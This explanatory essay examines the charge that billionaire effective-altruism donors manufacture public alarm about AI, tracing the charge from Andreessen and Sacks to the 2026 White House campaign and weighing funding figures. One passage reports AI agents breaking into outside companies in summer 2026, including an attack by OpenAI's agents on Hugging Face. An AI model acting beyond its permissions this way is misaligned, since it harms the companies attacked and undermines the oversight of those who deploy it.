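# The "Doomer-Industrial Complex" Charge: Is Alarm About AI Bought by Billionaire Donors?

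## What is the "doomer-industrial complex" charge, and whom does it accuse?

"Doomer-industrial complex" is a hostile name for the donors, research institutes and campaign groups that warn of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who use the phrase generally mean that a handful of very rich donors manufacture the alarm because they want governments to regulate the technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge in a post on X in November 2025. He argued that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic, meaning that it would be far lower without the donors' campaigns.

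Sacks cited a sum of more than $1 billion, which he took from the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought that AI would do more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks treated this gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, although the gap alone does not show what caused it. He cited the same percentages at Davos in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) attributed them to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The words "plot" and "brainwash" in the headline of Roytburg's article are the magazine's, not Sacks's.

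Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to a small circle that includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### The borrowed phrase

The name adapts "military-industrial complex", a phrase that US President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, made famous in his farewell address of January 1961. Eisenhower warned that a permanent arms industry and a large standing military could gain unwarranted influence over government, "whether sought or unsought". On that wording, the danger does not depend on a conspiracy. When the country feels threatened, arms makers sell more, officers command larger budgets, and members of Congress get factories in their districts. Each group therefore has its own reason to describe the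 threat as large and little reason to play it down.

Applied to AI, the phrase suggests a similar loop between funding and alarm. A researcher who depends on grants to study extinction has some reason to keep finding it likely, and a campaign group that raises money through fear needs people to stay afraid. That much seems fair, though it applies equally to a cancer charity.

The analogy is weaker on who profits. Arms makers profit from what governments pay them, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn give money away and appear to get nothing back. The comparison fully holds only if the donors get some return. Accusers usually say this return comes through Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose founders promised to be more careful about safety than their rivals. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in the company early, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and critics say the regulation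 the donors' movement promotes will favour it. Anthropic has answered that good governance of AI requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

### The accused

Weiss-Blatt places the four donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It began around Oxford philosophers, two of whom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Effective altruists have long favoured malaria charities, because mosquito nets and tablets are cheap and the deaths they prevent can be counted.

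The movement's arithmetic helps explain how it came to spend money on AI. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* describes the central tool, expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability so that options can be compared. Suppose that a malaria programme will almost certainly save 1,000 lives, and that an AI research programme of the same cost has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the research programme has an expected value of 8,000 lives and ranks higher. Longtermists, who hold that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present choices, reach a figure many times larger. The result depends on the one-in-a-million estimate, which nobody can measure. White, in *Effective obfuscation*, objects that this kind of reasoning lets a person justify almost any course of action in the name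 of effectiveness.

Only some effective altruists prioritize AI. Those who do have often gone to work at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing the technology could do both immense good and immense harm. This helps explain why accusers can treat AI companies and the people who want to restrain them as a single camp, and why Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026.

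Moskovitz is "by far" the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account. In 2012 Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, formed a partnership with GiveWell, which ranks charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still gets most of its money from the couple. Its AI grants fund technical research into keeping advanced systems under control, policy institutes, and training for people who want to enter the field. It also funds global health and scientific research, so only part of its total spending goes to AI. A spokesperson told Roytburg that much of its work focuses on science and technology because they have "drastically improved human well-being", and that it supports nonpartisan efforts to manage the risks of AI and realise the benefits.

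Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses mainly on AI risk. Organisations concerned with the long-term survival of civilisation apply to the fund, and a panel of advisers recommends grants.

Buterin is a donor to the Future of Life Institute, which is not his own fund. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, and it is best known for a March 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. In 2021, Buterin gave it a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency, a donation that Weiss-Blatt puts at $665 million in the title of one of her posts.

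Bankman-Fried gave through the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. The fund opened in February 2022 and stopped operating that November, when FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and his name adds considerable force to the charge because it links the movement to a famous crime. His funding is less useful for explaining public opinion in 2025, because the fund had stopped operating before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and so before most people had tried a modern chatbot. Grants it had already made could still have supported people for a time.

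The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which is hostile to the movement from the left, adds Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who are not among Weiss-Blatt's four. Both have publicly embraced and funded parts of effective altruism, although their giving as a whole fits the philosophy less neatly. The movement's rich patrons are therefore not the same group as the people who want AI regulated.

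The charge also extends well beyond the donors. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of entities, such as university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. Some want heavy regulation or a halt to the development of more powerful models, while others do technical work and call for neither. The term "AI safety groups" refers to the research, policy and campaign organisations on the map whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI.

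### How the money travels

A grant is money that a donor gives for a stated purpose without taking goods, shares or repayment in return, and its conditions can be loose. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes a Politico report on two grants that Open Philanthropy made in the spring of 2023 to RAND, a large American research institute. RAND received $5.5 million for work on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, the defence against dangerous pathogens. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both. These terms are compatible with both sides' arguments. Defenders can say that a donor who leaves spending to the recipient is not dictating results, and accusers can reply that Open Philanthropy had little need to dictate anything because Matheny was already a leading figure in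 effective altruism.

American law sorts groups that receive donations by what they may do in politics. A charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. An advocacy nonprofit may lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and it usually does not have to name them publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it discloses its donors, gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

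A phrase like "propaganda money" blurs these distinctions. The same donor may fund a university laboratory studying how to control AI systems and a committee buying television advertisements in a congressional race, but only the committee is trying to win votes. Opponents of regulation use the same legal forms. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* reported that Build American AI, an advocacy group that aims to fight state AI laws, is an affiliate of the super PAC network Leading the Future. By April 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, launched his own AI super PAC.

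### Five claims

Accusers seldom set the charge out as an argument with premises. Taken apart, it contains at least five claims:

- Concentration claim: a few donors pay for most AI safety work.
- Coordination claim: the groups they fund act together under a common plan.
- Effect claim: the money, and not events or experience, produced the alarm of the public and of lawmakers.
- Motive claim: the aim is regulation that gives the donors or favoured companies power or profit.
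- Discount claim: because of who paid, the warnings deserve less belief.

Different accusers stress different parts of the charge. Weiss-Blatt's research bears mainly on concentration, though she goes further when she concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" is "a top down one" and not a grassroots movement. Sacks's post is mainly about effect. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, makes the coordination and motive claims most plainly. It alleges that a network of founders, employees and activists has been "quietly advancing a hyper political project" to become gatekeepers of AI. The alleged method is regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. On this account, large companies could afford to comply but smaller competitors could not, which would leave the incumbents with a cartel.

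Accusers often leave the discount claim unstated, since calling something "propaganda" implies it without an argument. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) spells the claim out in order to oppose it. He says the accusers believe that anyone who traces the funding will conclude that worries about AI are a "psyop" with no grounding in reality. Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are trying to bring AI risk to public attention, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he thinks the industry insiders and political groups who promote the charge deserve the same scepticism.

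An example from another field shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose two wealthy families pay nearly every engineer who inspects a country's old dams. The concentration claim is then true, but the engineers may have no common plan and may contradict one another in print. People downstream may be frightened because a dam burst last spring, not because of anything an engineer wrote. The families may own no land or construction firm through which they could profit from the alarm. And if anyone can check the engineers' measurements, the source of their pay is no reason to doubt that the dams are cracked. Suppose instead that a thousand small cement makers, without consulting one another, each hire an inspector in the hope of selling repairs. The motive claim is then true, but the concentration and coordination claims are false.

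Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Grant records can largely settle the claim about concentration. The coordination claim needs signs of joint planning, since people who read the same books and share a donor will often use similar language without being told to. Showing effect requires evidence that the campaigns changed opinion and that it would not have changed anyway. Motive is harder to establish, because a donor might back a safety law either to protect an investment or out of sincere fear of the technology. The discount claim concerns how a reasonable person should treat testimony from an interested party, rather than money itself, and the answer may depend on whether the testimony can be supported without relying on the witness's word.

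Sacks's argument, as Roytburg reports it, goes more or less directly from concentration to effect: donors spent more than $1 billion, Americans distrust AI, and so the spending produced the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent newsletter on effective altruism, gave Roytburg three replies, each to a different claim. He denied that the donors are coordinated, calling the landscape "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks make out. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that the billionaires discuss. If so, the effect claim is somewhat weaker, because a campaign about extinction should have raised fear of extinction first, but Roytburg's article gives no polling to support Adelstein's description. Finally, he answered the discount claim by saying that if some wealthy people agree a risk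 is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". None of the three replies disputes that a few donors supply much of the money.

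## How did the charge spread from newsletters to the White House?

The charge began in 2023 as an argument within the technology industry. After the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause drew wide attention that March, some investors who opposed regulation responded by questioning the motives of the people who were worried. In June Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay describing professional AI-risk researchers as people paid to be doomers and arguing that some supporters of regulation stood to profit from it. His October manifesto listed "existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, with sustainability and other ideas that he blamed for demoralising society.

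Andreessen argued from incentives and did not trace particular grants to their recipients, but others soon did. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and in December Weiss-Blatt used her newsletter, AI Panic, to map the funders and the groups they supported. This made the charge much easier to repeat, because her readers could look up a grant and quote the sum without having to accept Andreessen's view of what drives people. At this stage the charge was mainly about the concentration of funding.

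### Sacks and the "influence operation"

Sacks took the charge into government in 2025. That spring Congress debated a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the clause. He had also warned that AI could soon eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and his company had just hired several former Biden administration officials.

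The hosts of the *All-In* podcast, including Sacks, criticized both Anthropic and effective altruists. They claimed that Anthropic timed its warnings to suit its fundraising. They accused effective altruists of astroturfing, which means making a campaign look like a spontaneous citizens' movement while hiding who funds or directs it. They also said that Open Philanthropy and its allies wanted "global AI governance" and had hard-left money behind them. In the same conversation, the hosts agreed that AI poses an existential risk but said the danger had not yet arrived. So in 2025 the best-known accusers accepted that the danger was real but complained that donors were exaggerating it and using it to gain power.

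By June, Sacks had extended the charge to Barack Obama. After the former president shared an article about AI and job losses, Sacks wrote on X that this was "not an accident, it's part of an influence operation". He said "Effective Altruist" billionaires had organised it and described their goal as a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions. He warned that anyone who repeated such claims uncritically might be falling for an astroturfed campaign by the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

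This was thin evidence. Sacks cited no grant or donor connected to Obama, and unemployment is not the risk that effective altruists mostly pay people to study. The podcast's own hosts expected AI to destroy many jobs, though they thought new ones would replace them. But the post did show that the charge, which in 2023 had covered people with grants to work on catastrophic risk, had stretched to include a politician who had no such grant and was talking about unemployment.

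Sacks put "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" in quotation marks, as writers often do with a borrowed expression, so he may not have coined it. The shorter "Doomer Industrial Complex" comes from his November 2025 post, and journalists have treated it as his own. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, introduces it as "what he calls" the groups. Such coverage is good evidence that Sacks made the phrase famous, but weaker evidence that he invented it. The November post also moved his focus from elite opinion to public opinion, since he was now explaining why most Americans distrusted AI rather than why Obama had shared an article, as he had in June.

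### A company and a party

Early in 2026 the charge became tied to a dispute over a military contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday around the end of February to drop its restrictions on military use of its models. If it refused, it would lose a $200 million contract and the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

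The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* presented the quarrel as an attempt by effective altruists to put their moral calculations above constitutional government. Its main evidence was that Anthropic had just loosened its own safety policy, citing competition, and had accepted investment from Qatar. The newsletter concluded that Anthropic held firm to its principles only when the American military was the customer. That criticism, if correct, counts against Anthropic's sincerity, but it does not show that any donor had a say in the contract. Anthropic's stated reasons were that AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons and that no law governed its use in mass surveillance, and neither reason depends on effective altruism.

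Hegseth complained that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini quotes these words among the attacks of September 2026 without dating them, but they seem to be about the contract dispute. If so, a cabinet member attacked effective altruism by name months before the administration began campaigning against it.

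By the summer, accusers had also made the charge partisan. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* put Moskovitz at the centre of a donor network whose political giving exceeded $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. By the group's own count, the donors had spent $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion, so about 86% of the headline figure had not yet been given away. Nor does the figure measure spending on AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Moskovitz's main grantmaker as a major force in public health and animal welfare. The partisan point was still useful to people trying to persuade a Republican White House, because they could present a dispute about technology as a dispute with the other side's donors.

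### The September campaign

The alarm that set off the administration's campaign came partly from inside the industry. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside companies over the summer, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed a slowdown.

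Accusers could point to a real funding link. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated the most serious of the break-ins, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder. But the break-in happened regardless of who paid for the investigation, and OpenAI had disclosed it.

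Trump responded on 14 September with a post about a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China, and he warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. The same day he told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes another post, in which he said that the people predicting destruction by AI had also predicted destruction by climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon learn whom they were working for.

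Calling the risk a hoax went well beyond the charge made on the podcast, where Sacks and his co-hosts had accepted that the risk was real and accused donors of exploiting it. A hoax implies deliberate deception, which leaves no room for sincere error. Trump did not say who was behind the deception, but his officials and allies said it was effective altruism.

A Defense Department account on X, DoWCTO, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The account's name appears to combine "Department of War", the administration's name for the department, with "chief technology officer". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left government but still advised Trump, repeated that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to what he called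 the Doomer Industrial Complex and were seeking rules that could handicap the United States against other countries. Scribner had gathered all of this into one article by 15 September, three days after Amodei's call.

Fox News published a piece on the money the same day. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, described Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and reported accusations that his ties to the movement were fuelling "what critics call a coordinated AI doomerism campaign". Fox News attributed the coordination claim to critics without asserting it. The article also featured a sum of $1 billion, which is different from the $1 billion Sacks had cited ten months earlier. Sacks's figure was for money that donors had already spent, while the Fox News figure was for a push that Coefficient Giving was considering.

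Two days later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was running a campaign of memes (images with short slogans, made for sharing) that cast effective altruists as the enemy. She illustrated the article with a picture from the Pentagon account. A campaign means that people in the administration had settled on effective altruism as a target, whereas a single slogan could have been one official's joke.

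Friendly newspapers and websites joined in. The New York Post ran a story linking effective altruism, which it called a "wacky cult", to Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown. The Daily Caller, a conservative website, used the label "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

It is hard to say whether any of this persuaded people. Forlini suggests that anti-AI sentiment grew after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll cannot show growth, and that summer's frightening news would be a more obvious cause of any rise. The poll does suggest that most of the public shared, in some form, a belief that the administration was attacking as fringe.

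### The memo

The most detailed statement of the new version came in a memo that began circulating among White House staff in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House had drafted it with Trump in mind. Their account does not indicate that the memo was an official statement of policy. Some later coverage did not make clear that its writer worked outside the White House. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article published by Khaleej Times, called it "a White House memo".

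The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", which is a compressed version of Weiss-Blatt's argument. Most of what Curi and Caputo quote is about something else. According to the adviser, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, lately, "possible machine minds over Americans". Each item takes something that some effective altruists do care about and presents it as a betrayal:

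- "Foreigners" refers to the malaria nets and other health programmes in poor countries with which the movement began.
- "Shrimp" refers to its work on animal welfare, which includes arguments that shrimp may be conscious.
- "Future hypothetical people" refers to longtermism.
- "Machine minds" refers to the question whether AI systems might one day deserve moral consideration.

Only the last two have much to do with AI. None of them bears on whether AI is dangerous or whether a donor's money changed anybody's mind. A person could think it absurd to worry about shrimp and still want a company to test its models before releasing them. The memo's list is meant to make readers who may never have thought about the technical questions feel that these people are not on their side. Curi and Caputo add that the adviser brought up abortion and veganism without directly tying those subjects to Amodei.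 The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, again without linking him to those subjects.

The adviser had more facts to draw on about Amodei himself. The memo names him among the people who "built" the network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot". The family connection is real, and a journalist would be right to report it, but it does not show that Karnofsky or the donors steered what Anthropic said, or that Anthropic steered them.

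Politics and personality also influenced the choice of target. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil, and a senior official said White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, but the memo did not build a case around any of them.

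Newsletters also turned towards philosophy. In *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, Malone and Malone begin with the familiar billionaires and foundations but devote much of their argument to longtermist arithmetic. They compare it to the "One Percent Doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, who held that the government should treat a one-percent chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty when deciding how to respond. The Malones argue that once an imagined disaster is large enough, its low probability no longer restrains anyone.

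This is a better argument than the one about shrimp, because it identifies a step in the reasoning that could be wrong. It works against someone whose whole case rests on a tiny chance multiplied by an enormous loss, but it has less force against the people it is mostly aimed at. As Forlini notes, many effective altruists who work on AI think it has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient. Their estimate may be wrong, but it is far higher than one in a million, so refuting it would take an argument about AI.

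By late September, the charge had shifted from Weiss-Blatt's question of who paid for the groups that warn about AI to the memo author's question of what sort of people effective altruists are. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* returned to the earlier version, naming grants and careers to support a claim that the whole episode was premeditated. But the philosophical version circulated inside the White House, and it is useful to an accuser because no audit of grants could refute it.

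### How the accused replied

Anthropic mostly responded by distancing itself from effective altruism, as it had been doing since well before the memo. Curi and Caputo contrasted the accusations with Daniela Amodei's 2025 remarks to Wired, in which she said of the movement, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has repeatedly told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement, and has also promoted the benefits of AI.

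This reply is only partly successful, because someone can have the ties without accepting the label. Scribner cites Time reporting that found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. AFP describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. A stronger reply would have been that the ties do not make his warnings false, but in public Anthropic mostly left that argument to others.

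Effective altruism's own organisations instead tried to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, told AFP in November that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to open up because people had become curious. He also objected to equating effective altruism with AI. He said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more of the money for many years.

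Robinson's point about the money is a fair answer to anyone who describes the movement as an AI lobby with a charitable front, but it doesn't answer the claim that the field's funding is concentrated. The people who attack the "doom pipeline" are talking about the field, and a minority share of a very large fortune can still cover most of a small field's budget.

Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that it was good for the movement to have no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader counts somewhat against the idea of a common plan, though donors who talk to each other could coordinate without one. The most awkward remark for the defence came from a supporter, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending the movement's conference in New York in October. He praised its early work on AI safety and said that without those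 pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He meant this as a compliment, but it is very close to the effect claim, and Sacks could have cited it in support of his charge. However, one enthusiast's impression of his own movement's importance is weak evidence about what moved the public.

The criticism came from at least one Democratic donor as well as from Trump's allies. The donor, a technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The campaign does not seem to have emptied the movement's conferences, however. Robinson pointed to attendance in New York as a sign that the movement was recovering from the years after FTX, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

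### Official inquiries

Trump had told critics of AI to beware, but the official steps that came closest to an investigation of the people who fund AI safety groups were about China. On 10 June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to examine whether foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party were trying to turn Americans against data centres. He relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, the think tank traced some of the opposition to groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American software entrepreneur and self-described communist who lives in Shanghai. Cotton acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs.

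On 21 July, six House Republicans followed with a letter asking the Justice Department to find out whether any group lobbying on AI infrastructure or chip exports should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to declare it. The members also cited a Fox News report that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. They did not mention Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving or effective altruism.

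This campaign has one link to AI safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) reported that Cotton also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the existential risk of AI that included Chinese scientists, one from Tsinghua University. Otherwise, the two networks alleged to be working against American AI are hard to reconcile, because they disagree about limiting chip exports to China, one of the main ways of holding it back. Fox News described Singham's groups as opponents of such limits, while Anthropic, the company in the "knot", has supported them. Trump's posts avoid this conflict by referring to unnamed "people that do not have the best interests of the United States in mind" without choosing between the networks.

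On 16 September, two days after the "SICK conspiracy" post, the Justice Department warned that anyone who takes part in public activity, including demonstrations, as an agent of a foreign power must register or risk up to five years in prison. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) interpreted the timing as a threat to people who protest against AI. That inference is understandable given the president's post, but the text of the warning does not settle whether it is right. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) noted that the department named nobody, did not mention AI or data centres, and affirmed the right to free expression. Hampton also reported that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who had claimed that China was paying opponents of his planned data centre in Utah, later admitted that he had "no evidence".

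No federal inquiry into Coefficient Giving or the other main AI safety donors appears to have become public by late November 2026, and a congressional inquiry had become less likely. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and take over subpoena power on 3 January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have been collecting what lawmakers say they will investigate. Their ten categories include chips, data centres and the White House's ties to industry, but none covers AI safety donors.

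## Do a few donors pay for most AI safety work?

The figure of more than $1 billion that Sacks quoted depends heavily on one gift. In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt published a newsletter post whose title put effective altruism's funding of the "AI existential risk" ecosystem at half a billion dollars. In a later post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves, she mentioned two summaries of public data that totalled $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, so she added it and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

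She adds up what donors linked to effective altruism have given to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She includes recipients based on their subject, so a laboratory that tests ways of controlling a model counts the same as a group that buys advertisements. An organisation's place on her map of the field likewise does not show how much money it receives or whether it campaigns.

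### What is in the billion

The Future of Life Institute received its $665 million in a joke cryptocurrency, and a large holding of such a coin can be hard to sell at the quoted price. In a rough table, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* values the gift at $600 million and spreads $300 million, a guess at what the institute could get for it, over ten years. This gives $30 million a year, but the overview says the institute would probably spend far less than that in 2024.

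Those were an outsider's guesses, and the sale may have raised more. The larger problem is that the gift doesn't become AI safety spending until the institute pays for someone's work, and it can invest the money for years before doing so.

Counting the gift can also lead to double counting, because the institute passes money on. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that the institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology. A total that includes both the institute's income and its grants would count that money twice. The institute has also contributed to grant rounds at Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy has given money to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the same movement. To avoid double counting, the table in the *Overview* lists only the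 smaller fund's money that is "not OpenPhil".

*Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* describes the same difficulty with several newer funds. Four of them were committing between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in a year, but it was unclear how much of this was additional money. One, Lightspeed Grants, got part of its funding from Tallinn. Sums this small would change a billion-dollar total very little, and the institute's $665 million is the only item large enough to change it much.

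Bankman-Fried's money could have distorted the totals more. *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* relayed a New York Times report that FTX had "given or promised" more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That sum mixes grants with investments, the largest of which was a stake of about $500 million in Anthropic. Investments are a poor measure of charity, since a bankrupt company's creditors can sell them. The sum also includes promises that FTX could no longer keep, and recipients risked having to return much of what it had paid. The FTX Future Fund's grants came to $132 million, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a page on the largely machine-written reference site Longterm Wiki, and only part of that was for AI safety.

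Weiss-Blatt's totals do not seem to include the $530 million, which is more than the whole of her $500 million summary. Her $883 million summary could include it only if all other donors had given about $350 million between them. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts Open Philanthropy's grants alone at $330 million by 2023, which would leave an implausibly small $20 million or so for Tallinn and everyone else. Either summary could still include a smaller amount of promised or reclaimed FTX money.

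The $1 billion figure was shaky when Weiss-Blatt first reached it, but actual spending has probably caught up since. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. Adding Open Philanthropy's $330 million up to 2023 gives a total of $780 million to $1.08 billion, before counting other donors' earlier grants or any money from 2025. The "more than $1 billion" that Sacks quoted in November 2025 was therefore probably about right, even though the arithmetic behind it was poor.

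### One dominant funder

In its early years, the field was funded by a small group of private donors, according to Campos and Schiff. Thiel was the lead donor to one of the first institutes to study extinction by AI, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy built up its AI programme from 2016 under Karnofsky and "quickly became the main grantmaker". It paid to train young researchers, keep existing institutes running and open many new ones. Campos and Schiff say that the importance of this funding is hard to overstate, and that it let one foundation express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

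Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest funder of AI safety work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on AI safety at about $400 million, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs its own funds, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from a funder called Macroscopic. With the smaller funds, the total is about $550 million, so Coefficient Giving supplies a little over 70% and the three largest funders together supply nearly 90%. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, another largely machine-written page, puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round at a similar $34.33 million, with 86% going to AI safety.

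Older figures are much smaller. For 2024, the *Overview* estimated $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. These add up to about $81 million, while the comparison with climate implies at least $450 million for the whole field. Both figures are for the same year, so growth cannot explain the gap. More likely, the two estimates define "AI safety" differently and some donations never appear in public records. Both estimates still show Open Philanthropy paying for most of the work, and in the *Overview* it supplied almost 80% of the three funds' total.

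These figures cover philanthropy, but AI companies also employ safety researchers. Longterm Wiki states that most safety research happens inside the leading companies, which would mean that donors pay for less than half of it. The *Overview* put company spending at only $30 million of a $189 million total. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question, and the answer also depends on whether work that makes a product behave better counts as safety research. But the accusers are mostly complaining about independent institutes and campaign groups, and company spending on researchers doesn't affect how much those groups rely on donors.

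*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate its staff and annual spending, which may give a better count. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, commissioned the work and planned to publish the results later that year. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, so sceptics will want to see the underlying data as well as the totals.

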